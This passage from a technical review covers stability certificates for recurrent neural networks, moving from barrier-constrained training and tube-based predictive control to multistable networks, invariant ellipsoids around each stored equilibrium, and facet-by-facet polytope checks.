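A network trained without regard to stability may have no certificate. Frank and colleagues therefore optimise the weights together with S, L, U, α and s. They argue that a regional constraint also suits the data better than a global one, since measurements cover only part of the state and input space.

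Their loss is the mean squared prediction error plus a barrier. Let N be the large block matrix and Gᵢ the containment matrix of unit i. With a weight ν > 0, the barrier is

ν [ −log det(−N) − Σ log det Gᵢ − log((1 − α²)s² − δ²) − log(1 − α) − log α ].

(The signs of the α terms are wrong in the printed loss.) Each term grows without limit as its constraint approaches violation. An eigenvalue of −N that drops to 0.01 contributes 4.6ν, and one that drops to 0.0001 contributes 9.2ν, so the gradient pushes the parameters away from violating the constraint. Training uses Adam, a standard form of stochastic gradient descent, and normally doesn't require solving a semidefinite program.

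N contains products of unknowns such as AS, because the weights and the certificate change together. A barrier can handle these products. *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022), which proposes log-determinant barriers for training in general, contrasts them with an alternating method that solves SDPs and so needs linear constraints. It also stresses that the parameters must be feasible at the start and after every update. The barrier alone does not guarantee this, because a gradient step has finite length and can jump across the boundary.

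Frank and colleagues check feasibility after each epoch, one pass through the training data. They attempt a Cholesky factorisation of −N and of every Gᵢ, which succeeds only for a positive definite matrix, and test the scalar conditions directly. Checking the determinant would not be enough, because if two eigenvalues of −N become negative in the same step, the determinant stays positive, its logarithm is finite, and the loss looks normal.

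When the check fails, the algorithm holds the weights, α and s fixed and solves an SDP for new S, L and U. This can succeed because a network may still have a certificate when the old one is no longer valid. If the SDP has no solution, the algorithm restores the parameters from before the update.

The initial network has A = 0.9I and B = 0, so the activation does not affect the state. The entries of C are random between −1 and 1, α is 0.99, and s = δ/√(1 − α²), which is about 7.1δ. Solving an SDP gives the remaining matrices. Since this network is linear and stable, a solution always exists, for example with L = 0 and no input coupling. If the region has to contain a ball of radius β, the SDP also requires s²S − β²I to be positive semidefinite.

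An earlier paper with the same first author, *Robust Recurrent Neural Network to Identify Ship Motion in Open Water* (Frank, Aspandi and colleagues, 2022), used a cruder safeguard. It trained tanh networks with a similar barrier under a global constraint on the gain, the ratio of output energy to input energy. If an update violated the constraint, the algorithm tried up to 100 shorter steps, and training stopped if none worked. On data from a simulated patrol ship, the constrained network was less accurate than unconstrained networks when the test data resembled the training data, and comparable when it came from outside that distribution. A global constraint can therefore reduce accuracy on a more complicated task than the one below.

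### After training

Once the weights are final, Frank and colleagues keep them and α fixed and solve one more SDP, which minimises 1/s². This maximises s, and therefore the admissible input. They describe it as enlarging the region, but a larger s does not guarantee a larger ellipsoid, because the ellipsoid's size depends on s²S and S is also free to change.

For the unit with α² = 5/6, maximising s gives a certificate that holds for inputs up to about 0.34 but covers only states within ±1.06. The certificate with s² = 3/8 holds for inputs up to 0.25 and covers states within ±1.5. To enlarge the region for a given δ, one can set s² = δ²/(1 − α²) and maximise log det S subject to the same conditions, which is also a convex problem.

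### The two-state experiment

Frank and colleagues simulated 900 trajectories of 50 steps each (45,000 data points) from the two-state deadzone system, which satisfies the conditions of Theorem 5 with L ≠ 0. Six hundred trajectories started at random states with both coordinates between −6 and 6, and the other 300 started at zero. Half of the trajectories had a sinusoidal input and half had uniform random noise as input. Some starting states lay outside the invariant ellipsoid, and some trajectories diverged.

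They compared three networks with two deadzone units each. Training took about 50 minutes per network on a laptop, for 4,000 epochs.

| Constraint during training | Normalized error on test data | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016 | none |
| Global sector (H = 0) | 0.016 | all states and inputs |
| Generalized sector (free H) | 0.00057 | one ellipsoid and one input bound |

The globally constrained network has an error almost 30 times that of the regional one. A large gap was to be expected, because a globally stable network cannot reproduce trajectories that diverge. The regional network reproduced both diverging and non-diverging trajectories, and its trajectories diverged for the same starting states as the true system's.

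The advantage over the unconstrained network, a factor of 2.8, is harder to interpret. Unconstrained training also searches over every network that satisfies the regional constraint, so the constraint can only improve the fit by helping the optimiser find a better network, through the starting point or the barrier's effect on the optimisation path. The paper reports one value per method and no repeated runs, so the difference could be partly chance.

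The experiment tests the method under favourable conditions. The data come from a system of the same form as the model, with the same number of states and units and a valid certificate of its own, so an exact solution exists. One might not exist for real measurements, which Frank and colleagues leave to future work. They also call their constraints conservative. The experiment uses only two states and two units, so it does not show how the region shrinks or how often the repair step fails in larger networks.

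The result is also limited to the deadzone. This covers saturated networks through the change of variables above, but the generalized sector condition fails for tanh. La Bella and colleagues use a second sector for the gap between saturation and tanh. It holds for every v, with or without an input, so it could be added to Theorem 5 with the drawback already described, though Frank and colleagues do not do this.

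### Bounding the distance between two trajectories

Trajectories in an invariant set need not approach each other, as the unit tanh(2h) showed, and the same can happen in a regional certificate with inputs. For the tanh version of the unit, h⁺ = 1.5h − tanh(h) + u with |u| ≤ 0.2, the interval ±1.346 is invariant. Under the constant input 0.2, however, both 0.460 and 1.346 are equilibria, so trajectories that start at these two points never approach each other.

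*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, by Ravasio, La Bella, Farina and Ballarino, gives conditions for incremental input-to-state stability within a region. This property requires an invariant set in which the distance between any two trajectories is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on their initial distance and decays to zero over time, and the other depends on the largest difference between their inputs.

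The proof uses the paper's bound on chords between any two points of an interval. With q = v − φ(v) as before, Δ for the difference between two trajectories and a parameter g ≥ 1, it reads

Δq(Δv − gΔq) ≥ 0.

With g = 1 it holds everywhere. For larger g, it holds while both arguments stay in an interval that shrinks as g grows. The paper computes this interval numerically for general activations. For tanh, the endpoints have the closed form ±artanh(1/√g), which gives ±1.87 for g = 1.1, ±0.88 for g = 2 and ±0.55 for g = 4.

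In the unit above, two trajectories under the same input approach each other as long as both stay within about ±0.88, where the slope of 1.5h − tanh(h) is below 1. This interval also allows the largest inputs, up to about 0.266 in magnitude, without the state leaving it. In larger intervals, states near the edge move apart, and the input limit is smaller.

For a full network, the solver looks for a P that makes V(Δh) = ΔhᵀPΔh satisfy

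V(Δh⁺) − V(Δh) ≤ −ΔhᵀQΔh + ΔdᵀRΔd,

where d collects the disturbances, the inputs that the controller does not choose, and Q and R are further unknown matrices. The equilibrium is itself a trajectory with zero disturbance. Comparing any other trajectory with it turns a statement about distances into one about invariance. If R is scaled so that dᵀRd ≤ 1, and Q − P/γ is positive semidefinite, then

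V(h⁺ − h*) ≤ (1 − 1/γ) V(h − h*) + 1,

so the ellipsoid V(h − h*) ≤ γ is invariant. This is the level δ²/(1 − α²) again, with δ = 1 and α² = 1 − 1/γ.

Containment is a stricter requirement than in the theorem of Frank and colleagues, because the incremental sector restricts the arguments to intervals. Each interval has to contain the sum of the argument at the equilibrium, its variation over the ellipsoid and the effect of the disturbance. The paper bounds the last two together through a single matrix inequality, which is exact only when they are equally large. If the ellipsoid contributes 1 and the disturbance 0.1, the sum is 1.1, but the inequality requires room for about 1.42. For small disturbances this shrinks the certified region by a factor of up to √2 in every direction.

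As with the narrowed sectors of La Bella and colleagues, a large enough g makes the main inequality solvable whenever some linear feedback stabilises the linearization. However, one can no longer shrink the ellipsoid until it fits inside the intervals, because it must stay large enough to contain the state despite the disturbances. The paper notes that no solution may exist for a chosen set-point if the disturbances are too large or the region is too small.

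### From invariant ellipsoids to predictive control

As in the earlier pH design, an observer estimates the hidden state. The observer is a copy of the network, corrected at each step using the measured output. The paper first computes an invariant ellipsoid for the estimation error. It then treats this error as a bounded disturbance when designing the feedback gain K, and obtains a second ellipsoid, this one for the state estimate.

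With a fixed gain, the second ellipsoid is also the set of starting estimates from which the guarantee holds, and it can be small. Model predictive control enlarges that set. At each step, the controller plans N inputs ahead by optimisation, applies the first and then plans again. The plan uses the network without noise or disturbances, and the input actually applied is

u = ũ + K(ĥ − h̃),

where ũ and h̃ are the planned input and state, and ĥ is the estimate. By incremental stability, ĥ − h̃ stays in an invariant ellipsoid, so the real trajectory stays in a tube around the planned one. An invariant set centred on a fixed equilibrium would not be enough here, because the plan moves.

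The optimisation tightens every limit by the width of the tube. If the output has to stay below 9 and the tube can add 0.1, the planned output must stay below 8.9. The activation arguments along the plan must also stay in narrowed intervals, so that the local sector bounds hold for the real trajectory. At the end of the horizon, the plan has to reach a terminal ellipsoid where the fixed gain can take over. The tube's ellipsoid should be as small as possible, because a larger one tightens the plan's limits further, while the terminal ellipsoid should be as large as possible. The paper computes the two ellipsoids with separate SDPs.

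By Theorem 9, if the first optimisation problem has a solution and the initial estimation error lies in its ellipsoid, every later problem also has a solution. Inputs and outputs then stay within their limits at every step, and the output converges to a neighbourhood of the set-point whose size depends on the two ellipsoids.

### The numerical example

The paper tests the design on the pH-neutralisation benchmark, with a network of eight states, five tanh units and a 15-second sampling time. The flow rate must stay between 11.2 and 17.2 and the pH between 5.94 and 9.13, and the measured pH has noise of up to ±0.01. The paper compares three controllers that share the gain K: the fixed gain alone, and predictive control with N = 3 and N = 10. For each target pH, it computes the range of initial steady pH values from which each controller can reach the target without violating a limit.

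The fixed gain gave the smallest range, and the range grew considerably from N = 3 to N = 10. Planning took 0.34 seconds per step on average, far less than the sampling time. In a simulation with N = 10 and a sequence of set-points, the inputs and outputs stayed within their limits and tubes.

The simulated process is a first-principles model, but the guarantee covers only the network identified from its data. The theory can treat the mismatch between the two as a disturbance only if a bound on it is known. The example sets a bound for the measurement noise, and the paper leaves estimating a disturbance set from input and output data to future work. The evidence that the controller works on this process therefore comes from the simulation rather than the proof.

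In a follow-up, *Decentralised model predictive control of recurrent neural network models*, Ravasio, Farina and Ballarino (2026) apply the tube to plants made of several coupled subsystems, each with its own network and controller. Each subsystem treats the deviation of its neighbours' inputs from equilibrium as a disturbance. The limits on those inputs bound the disturbance in advance, so the subsystems need to share only their equilibrium inputs. The method relies on global incremental stability, so it does not use the local sector bounds and does not apply to plants that have only a regional certificate.

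## Networks with several equilibria

In the regional methods described so far, each ellipsoid surrounds a single equilibrium. If a network has to remember a discrete choice, such as which of two commands it received, after its input returns to a constant value, it needs at least one attractor for each choice, and the simplest kind of attractor is a stable equilibrium. If every trajectory converged to the same equilibrium, the states that encode the two commands would become arbitrarily close, and no readout of finite precision could tell them apart.

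Multistability is the property of having several stable states. *Multistability Analysis for Recurrent Neural Networks with Unsaturating Piecewise Linear Transfer Functions* describes it as necessary for applications such as decision making. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, require a network with memory to hold information for any length of time and to prevent irrelevant inputs from erasing it. The second requirement concerns invariant sets under bounded inputs.

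### Why no global certificate can exist

Let h₁ and h₂ be stable equilibria under the same constant input, and let V be a quadratic function centred at h₁. V cannot strictly decrease everywhere away from h₁, because a state at h₂ never moves. V must also increase along some trajectories, because a state close to h₂ where V is slightly smaller than V(h₂) converges to h₂.

This argument works for every continuous V that has no local minimum at h₂, so a more flexible function than the quadratic helps only if it has a local minimum at each stable equilibrium. Global incremental stability also fails, because the distance between the two constant trajectories never shrinks.

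### A unit that stores one bit

The smallest example is

h⁺ = 2 tanh(h) + u,

which has A = 0, B = 2, C = 1, D = 0 and E = 1. It is the earlier unit tanh(2h) with the state measured on a scale twice as large, plus an input. Without input, its equilibria solve h = 2 tanh(h), which gives 0 and about ±1.915. The update has slope 2 at 0, so small deviations double at each step, and slope 0.166 at ±1.915, so small deviations there shrink to a sixth. The sign of h stores the bit.

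We can certify the positive equilibrium, h ≈ 1.915, using the chords of 2 tanh(h) through that point. The slope of each chord is the factor by which one step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium.

| Other end of the chord | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.252 |
| 0.881 | 0.485 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.176 |
| −1 | 1.179 |
| −1.915 | 1 |

The slope exceeds 1 for every end point between −1.915 and 0. For example, the state −1 moves to −1.523, which is farther from 1.915. A sector that holds for all states therefore includes slopes above 1, and the global method fails. A local sector works as long as the interval contains only positive states.

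Consider the interval of radius r around 1.915, and let p = 1.915 − r > 0 be its lower end. Since tanh is concave for positive arguments, the steepest chord is the one to p. If its slope is k, the distance x from the equilibrium satisfies

|x⁺| ≤ k|x| + δ for |x| ≤ r and |u| ≤ δ,

so the interval is invariant if δ ≤ r(1 − k). The right-hand side equals 2 tanh(p) − p. It is largest where the slope of 2 tanh is exactly 1, at p ≈ 0.881. There r ≈ 1.034 and k ≈ 0.485, and the largest input bound is

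δ = √2 − artanh(1/√2) ≈ 0.5328.

The quadratic method gives the same number. With V = x² and α² = k,

V(x⁺) ≤ k V(x) + u²/(1 − k),

and the resulting level is x² ≤ δ²/(1 − k)², which is r² at the largest δ.

No set of positive states is invariant under all inputs between −δ and δ if δ > 0.5328. Since 2 tanh(h) − h never exceeds 0.5328 for positive h, an input held at −δ lowers the state by at least δ − 0.5328 at every step until it is no longer positive. This holds for sets of any shape, so using an interval does not reduce the allowable input bound in this example.

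For smaller inputs there is a range of invariant intervals centred at 1.915:

| δ | Smallest radius | Largest radius | Lowest certified state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 1.814 | 0.101 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 1.653 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.569 | 1.455 | 0.460 |
| 0.5328 | 1.034 | 1.034 | 0.881 |

The smallest interval gives how far noise can move a state that starts at the equilibrium, and the largest gives the starting states from which noise cannot flip the stored bit.

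### The input threshold and the cost of training

Bengio and colleagues study the same unit with a general weight w, a⁺ = w tanh(a) plus an input. For w > 1 it has two attractors, and there is an input threshold below which the state keeps its sign for ever. A constant input of the opposite sign above the threshold flips the state in finitely many steps. The calculation above gives the threshold as

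√(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w).

| w | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.078 |
| 1.5 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 1.303 |
| 4 | 2.147 |

The state takes longer to change sign the closer the input is to the threshold. With w = 2 and a starting state of −1.915, an input of 1 makes the state positive in three steps, while an input of 0.54 needs roughly 40. The inputs to a memory unit must therefore be above the threshold while the unit stores a new value and below it while the unit keeps that value. An invariant set that preserves the sign can describe the unit only while it keeps a value.

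Bengio and colleagues also prove a general bound. If the slope of the update is at most λ < 1 in a ball of radius d around the trajectory without input, the state stays in that moving ball under inputs of size up to (1 − λ)d. This bound uses the steepest tangent in the ball, while the calculation above uses the steepest chord through the equilibrium. For w = 2, the best choice of d is about 0.59, which gives a bound of 0.299, smaller than the 0.533 from the chord. But the slope condition also ensures that any two trajectories that stay in the ball under the same input approach each other.

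The contraction that protects the bit also makes it hard to learn to store one. Near the equilibrium, the derivative of the state with respect to its value 20 steps earlier is 0.166²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the gradient carries almost no information about early inputs. Bengio and colleagues trained this single unit to hold a bit for T steps, with noise as the later input. With an initial weight of 1.25 and a noise variance of 0.2, convergence became extremely difficult for large T. The standard deviation of this noise is about 0.45, nearly six times the threshold at the initial weight. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so over an unlimited run some input will flip the sign, whatever the weight.

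### One ellipsoid for each equilibrium

For a network with n units, the procedure is to find the equilibria, shift the coordinates to each one, solve a local SDP for each, and check that the ellipsoids are disjoint.

Running the network under constant input from many starting states can find stable equilibria. Newton's method applied to h = Ah + Bφ(Ch + Dū + b) + Eū can also find unstable ones. Neither method is guaranteed to find every equilibrium. If one is missed, the other certificates still hold, but the choice stored by the missed equilibrium remains uncertified. For steep sigmoids, *Equilibria and their Stability in Networks with Steep Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (2021) replaces each activation with a switch and uses the resulting combinatorial data to predict all equilibria of a continuous-time network and their stability.

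After the shift, each unit has its own sector about its own operating point, and here the upper slope matters as much as the lower one. The earlier local conditions left it at 1. In a tanh network without biases, that forces V to decrease along h⁺ = (A + BC)h, the linearization at the origin. If the origin is unstable, as in the one-bit unit, the condition fails at every other equilibrium too. The SDP therefore needs both slopes, aᵢ and bᵢ. With x and s for the shifted state and argument, ũ for the deviation from the constant input and w for the shifted activation output, it looks for P and Λ such that

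V(x⁺) − α²V(x) − |ũ|² + 2 Σ Λᵢ(wᵢ − aᵢsᵢ)(bᵢsᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0

for all x, w and ũ. The condition remains linear in P and Λ for fixed α and fixed slopes. On the ellipsoid V ≤ ℓ, with ℓ = δ²/(1 − α²), the argument of unit i must stay within its interval ±rᵢ even when the input enters directly, so

√(ℓ cᵢP⁻¹cᵢᵀ) + |dᵢ|δ ≤ rᵢ,

where cᵢ and dᵢ are the i-th rows of C and D. For fixed δ, this too becomes an LMI in P.

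Two ellipsoids with centres c₁ and c₂ and matrices P₁ and P₂ are disjoint exactly when some vector q satisfies

qᵀ(c₂ − c₁) > √(qᵀP₁⁻¹q) + √(qᵀP₂⁻¹q).

The search for q is a small convex problem. If both certificates use the same constant input and α < 1, a suitable q must exist, because under that input a state in both ellipsoids would have to converge to two different equilibria. Failure to find q would then indicate a numerical error. If the equilibria belong to different constant inputs, or the certificates prove only invariance, the ellipsoids may overlap, and the search is needed to show that they are disjoint. For a linear readout qᵀh, the same inequality also shows whether a single threshold on the output separates the two choices.

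A pair of coupled units shows that the choices in one network can differ in robustness. Let h⁺ = W tanh(h) + u, where W has rows (2, 0.3) and (0.3, 2). The network has four stable equilibria, one for each pair of signs. By symmetry, a ball is a reasonable shape for the certificate. Since W stretches no vector by more than 2.3, the one-unit calculation carries over:

| Equilibria | Radius of the ball | Certified bound on \|u\| | No set can exceed |
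|---|---|---|---|
| ±(2.249, 2.249) | 1.272 | 0.752 | 0.825 |
| ±(1.555, −1.555) | 0.577 | 0.203 | 0.255 |

The last column limits every invariant set that contains the equilibrium and on which both units keep their signs, because a constant input to one unit flips that unit once the input exceeds the listed size. Each unit reinforces the other when their signs agree and pulls it towards zero when they differ. For |u| ≤ 0.5, the network reliably stores the states in which the signs agree, but not those in which they differ. If the coupling grows from 0.3 to about 0.65, the two mixed-sign equilibria become unstable even without input.

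### Unstable equilibria and basin boundaries

A single continuous unit with two stable states always has an unstable equilibrium between them. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2026) proves a similar result for networks that follow a learned energy function in continuous time. If the energy has two or more minima, the network has at least one further equilibrium that is neither a local minimum nor asymptotically stable.

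An unstable equilibrium has no local certificate of convergence if its linearization has an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1, because V would have to decrease along a direction in which the state moves away. An invariant set can contain such a point, but then it also contains states that leave the point's neighbourhood. In the one-bit unit, a state of 0.001 takes ten steps to rise above 0.881, so a network can stay near an unstable equilibrium for some time before it settles.

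Inputs turn the boundary between the two basins into a band. For |u| ≤ 0.25, the unit's positive certificate covers states from 0.262 upwards. A state of 0.2 is in the positive basin, but three inputs of −0.25 take it through 0.145 and 0.037 to −0.175. Allowed inputs can send any state with |h| < 0.262 to either side, so a proof that assigns such a state to one choice would be wrong.

In several dimensions the basin boundary can be curved, while an ellipsoid is convex and symmetric about its equilibrium, so the nearest part of the boundary limits its extent in every direction. In the one-bit unit the positive basin is unbounded, but a symmetric interval around 1.915 cannot extend past 3.83. States outside the ellipsoid often still converge, and simulation can show how many. *Basins of Attraction to Multiple Fixed Points in Discrete-time Hysteresis Neural Networks* (2026) computes the basins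 numerically for a network with a threshold parameter and finds that tuning the parameter can make them nearly equal in size. Such a computation describes the basins without input and does not measure their margin against noise.

### Equilibria that form a line

Some networks store a continuous value, such as a position, in a connected set of equilibria. *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) defines a continuous attractor as a set of equilibria that are all stable, meaning that a state starting close enough to one of them stays close to it. A state displaced from an equilibrium need not return to it.

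Without input, every h between −1 and 1 is an equilibrium of the unit h⁺ = sat(h + u). The update has slope 1 on this interval, so V cannot decrease there, and no decay factor α below 1 is valid. A constant input of 0.01 moves the state from −1 to 1 in 200 steps. When inputs are bounded by any δ > 0, no interval shorter than [−1, 1] is invariant, so no positive input bound guarantees that the unit keeps its stored value. By comparison, the one-bit unit keeps its sign indefinitely under inputs up to 0.533.

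An invariant set can still limit motion away from the line. For example, if a second state follows h₂⁺ = 0.5h₂ + u₂ with |u₂| ≤ δ, the strip |h₂| ≤ 2δ is invariant regardless of the first state. In ellipsoid terms, P has a zero eigenvalue along the line, so saturation must bound the state in that direction.

### One large set around all the equilibria

A single set that contains every equilibrium is much easier to obtain. In the one-bit unit, |h⁺| ≤ 2 + δ for every state, so the interval [−(2 + δ), 2 + δ] is invariant for inputs of any size. It contains both stored values and the unstable point between them, so knowing that h lies in it does not determine the sign of h. The proof also holds for inputs that can flip the bit.

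The bounded-region argument in *A Basic Recurrent Neural Network Model* is of this kind. The centre of its quadratic function need not be an equilibrium, and the paper suggests choosing the centre to tighten the region, although it uses zero in its own calculation. For the one-bit unit, moving the centre cannot help, because the region must contain both 1.915 and −1.915, and any ellipsoid that does so also contains every point between them.

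A network can have a large invariant set even if it has no stable equilibrium that could store a memory. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) gives conditions under which a two-unit network has nine equilibria, and others under which the origin is the only equilibrium and is unstable. The square [−1, 1]² is invariant in both cases. In the second case, almost every trajectory keeps moving inside the square, for example in a cycle.

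The large set bounds the state while a strong input writes a new value, and the small ellipsoid guarantees that the network keeps that value once the inputs are weak again.

### What the multistability literature proves

Research on multistability starts from conditions on the weights instead of a numerical search. *An Overview of the Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) divides the results into complete stability and multistability. A network is completely stable if every trajectory converges to an equilibrium, which may depend on the starting state. Multistability results give the number of equilibria and show which are stable.

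Most of these results concern continuous-time networks, often with delayed connections. Cheng, Lin and Shih (2006), in *Multistability in recurrent neural networks*, derive conditions for several stable equilibria from a geometrical picture and estimate their basins. Cheng and Shih (2009), in *Complete Stability in Multistable Delayed Neural Networks*, obtain 3ⁿ equilibria and 2ⁿ invariant sets for n units, and prove that every solution converges to a single equilibrium. Other activations allow more:

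| Result | Equilibria | Stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Shih | 3ⁿ | 2ⁿ invariant sets |
| *Stability analysis of multiple equilibria for recurrent neural networks with time-varying delays* | (2m + 1)ⁿ | (m + 1)ⁿ |
| *Multistability of recurrent neural networks with time-varying delays* | (4k − 1)ⁿ | (2k)ⁿ |

The integers m and k depend on the class of activation functions. The counts are powers because n uncoupled units, each with m + 1 stable equilibria and m unstable ones between them, have every combination of these as equilibria. Setting m = 2k − 1 in the second row gives the third.

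The one-bit unit shows why the combinations persist under some coupling. In h⁺ = W tanh(h) + u, the other units can change the input to unit i by at most the sum of |Wᵢⱼ| over j ≠ i, because tanh never exceeds 1 in size. If every diagonal weight is 2 and this sum plus the input bound δ is at most 0.5328 for each unit, every unit keeps its sign once it is beyond ±0.881. All 2ⁿ sign patterns then have invariant regions, which n scalar checks are enough to prove. By Brouwer's theorem, each region contains an equilibrium for every constant input within the bound. For the coupled pair above, the condition allows inputs of up to about 0.232 in size to each unit in all four patterns.

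The restriction is severe in large networks. With 100 units and no input, the average coupling can be at most 0.533/99, or about 0.005, compared with a self-connection of 2. Trained networks seldom have coupling this weak relative to their self-connections. *Collective Hysteresis and Multistability in Threshold Networks* (2026) relaxes the restriction by treating blocks of units as the basic elements. If each of m blocks has r stable equilibria and the coupling between blocks is weak enough, the full network has at least rᵐ equilibria that are stable against arbitrary perturbations. As the coupling grows, the mixed combinations disappear, as they did in the pair of units.

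Theorems about the number and stability of equilibria also apply only to the kind of model they were proved for, discrete-time or continuous-time. The network h⁺ = −2 tanh(h) and the differential equation dh/dt = −h − 2 tanh(h) both have a single equilibrium, at 0. Every trajectory of the differential equation converges to it, but from any nonzero start the network's state approaches a cycle that alternates between about 1.915 and −1.915.

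Some of this work allows inputs that vary over time. *Multistability and convergence in delayed neural networks* proves that 2ⁿ stable equilibria exist, along with invariant regions, and extends the result to 2ⁿ limit cycles under time-periodic inputs. *Multi-almost periodicity and invariant basins of general neural networks* (2009) treats almost periodic inputs and obtains 2ⁿ invariant product regions. Both papers use the regular pattern of the input to conclude that the state follows one too, but invariance alone requires only a bound on the input's size.

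For ReLU-type units, *Multistability Analysis for Recurrent Neural Networks with Unsaturating Piecewise Linear Transfer Functions* derives boundedness conditions based on local inhibition, in which units suppress one another strongly enough to prevent growth. The paper also studies convergence to the equilibria.

A network with n units could have 2ⁿ stable equilibria, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100, so solving one SDP for each is impossible when n is large. However, a network trained to distinguish ten commands may use only ten of these equilibria, and ten SDPs are enough for those.

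### Neural differential equations with exact basins

*Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed ellipsoid with a learned shape. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a continuous-time model dx/dt = f(x) in which a neural network defines f. The paper's model learns f together with a Lyapunov function V, and the basin of attraction of the equilibrium at the origin is exactly the set V < 1.

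The construction uses an equation that Zubov introduced. In the form used here, V is zero at the equilibrium, approaches 1 at the edge of the basin, and changes along trajectories at the rate

dV/dt = −(1 − V²) g(x),

where g is positive away from the equilibrium. For example, dx/dt = −x + x³ has a stable equilibrium at 0 and unstable ones at ±1. The function V = x²/(2 − x²) satisfies the equation with g = x², and V reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1.

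To enforce the equation, Harting and colleagues split the output of an arbitrary network into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient of V. They keep the perpendicular part and replace the parallel part with the value the equation requires. The learned model therefore has the stated basin by design, without an SDP or a check after training.

They also explain why earlier designs of this type, which force V to decay at a fixed relative rate everywhere, fit bounded basins badly. The boundary of a basin consists of trajectories, so if that boundary is a level set of V, the true system keeps V constant there. A model with forced decay must then be wrong at the boundary unless V becomes infinitely steep. Other designs let V have several minima, which allows several stable equilibria, but they give no explicit basin for any of them.

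With suitable networks for f and V, the new model class can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium, on any compact part of its basin that contains a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The model's basins need not be convex, and Harting and colleagues test it on systems with non-convex basins. They consider the region estimates from LMI methods generally conservative, and say that the SDPs need a lot of computation and are prone to numerical problems for networks with many neurons.

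However, each model can have only one stable equilibrium, because V has its only critical point at the origin and increases along trajectories outside the basin, where V > 1. A bistable system would therefore need a separate model for each basin. The equation also has no input. As with the half-line h > 0 in the one-bit unit, arbitrarily small inputs can push a state near the edge of the set V < 1 out of it. A guarantee under bounded inputs would require a smaller level set on whose boundary V decreases fast enough to outweigh the worst input.

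## Boxes, polytopes and step-by-step reachable sets

Every hidden state of a plain ReLU network is non-negative, and an ellipsoid fits such a set of states badly because it is symmetric about its centre. A polytope Gh ≤ g can follow the shape more closely, and checking its invariance means solving one optimisation problem per facet (flat face).

### Checking a polytope facet by facet

The polytope is invariant exactly when, for every facet inequality qᵀh ≤ g, the largest value of qᵀh⁺ over all states in the polytope and all allowed inputs is at most g. The constraints of these maximization problems may contain constants, so a bias can stay inside the activation without the coordinate shift that the ellipsoid methods needed.

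For a ReLU network the only nonlinear constraint is w = max(0, v). Suppose that the argument of a unit lies between α and β over the polytope. If α ≥ 0 the unit is the identity, and if β ≤ 0 its output is zero. If α < 0 < β the unit is unstable, in the sense that it can switch, and the problem needs a variable z that is either 0 or 1:

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ v,  w ≤ βz,  w ≤ v − α(1 − z).

Setting z = 1 forces w = v, and setting z = 0 forces w = 0. With one z for each unstable unit and a polytope of inputs, the facet check is a mixed-integer linear program whose maximum is exact. A unit whose output has a negative coefficient in the objective needs no z, because maximising the objective already pushes w down to the larger of 0 and v.

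Consider two ReLU units that inhibit each other:

h₁⁺ = max(0, 0.5h₁ − h₂ + u₁),  h₂⁺ = max(0, 0.5h₂ − h₁ + u₂),  with |u₁| ≤ δ and |u₂| ≤ δ.

The box [0, 2δ]² is invariant, because neither unit can exceed 0.5 · 2δ + δ = 2δ. The facet h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2δ cuts the box in half, leaving the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2δ, 0) and (0, 2δ). The triangle is also invariant, because h₁⁺ + h₂⁺ is at most 2δ for every on/off pattern. With both units active, the sum is −0.5(h₁ + h₂) + u₁ + u₂, which is at most 2δ. With only one active, it is at most 0.5 · 2δ + δ = 2δ, and with neither active it is zero. The global ellipsoid method finds no invariant ellipsoid here, because the weight matrix has the eigenvalue 1.5 along (1, −1), a direction that points out of the set of non-negative states.

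Letting z take any value from 0 to 1 turns the check into an ordinary linear program, which is much quicker to solve. This relaxation replaces the graph of ReLU with the triangle between the graph and the chord from (α, 0) to (β, β). With argument intervals computed from the box, the linear program for the two units gives only the bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ 3.2δ, which cuts off a corner containing 8 per cent of the box's area.

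### Bounds for tanh

Tanh has no exact linear description, so the program bounds it above and below with straight lines. Where the argument is positive, tanh is concave, and enough tangents give an upper bound as tight as desired. No concave upper bound can be this tight on an interval with zero in its interior. On [−1, 1], the best one exceeds tanh by up to 0.11. Cutting the interval at −0.5 and 0 reduces the largest gap to 0.023, but choosing a piece separately for each unit brings back the binary variables.

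Barabanov and Singh (2015), in *Stability of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks and Nonlinear optimization problems*, study the maximisation directly. With the state measured at the input of the activations, the objective for one facet is a sum Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ), which is neither concave nor convex and so could have many local maxima. They give conditions on φ under which it has at most one local maximum on any hyperplane. For example, on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, the only local maximum of tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) is at (1, 1), where the sum is 1.523. On the line x₁ + x₂ = −2 there is no local maximum, because (−1, −1) is a minimum and the sum rises towards zero as the two coordinates move apart.

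The proof uses the curvature of the sum. After sign changes that make all the coefficients cᵢ positive, a local maximum can have at most one negative coordinate. Where all coordinates are positive, the sum is concave, so it has at most one maximum there. For a polytope, the theorem limits the number of candidate maxima inside each facet, but a search must still cover the edges and corners where facets meet.

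### Cost and tightness as the network grows

For a plain network with a non-decreasing activation, computing a box bound requires no optimisation. The largest next value of unit i occurs at the largest vᵢ, which is a weighted sum of the box's half-widths plus a constant.

| Set | Computation | For 100 ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Box | one weighted sum per facet | 200 sums |
| Polytope with m facets | one mixed-integer program per facet | up to 100 binary variables in each |
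| Ellipsoid, global sector | one SDP, which also finds the set | 5,150 unknowns |

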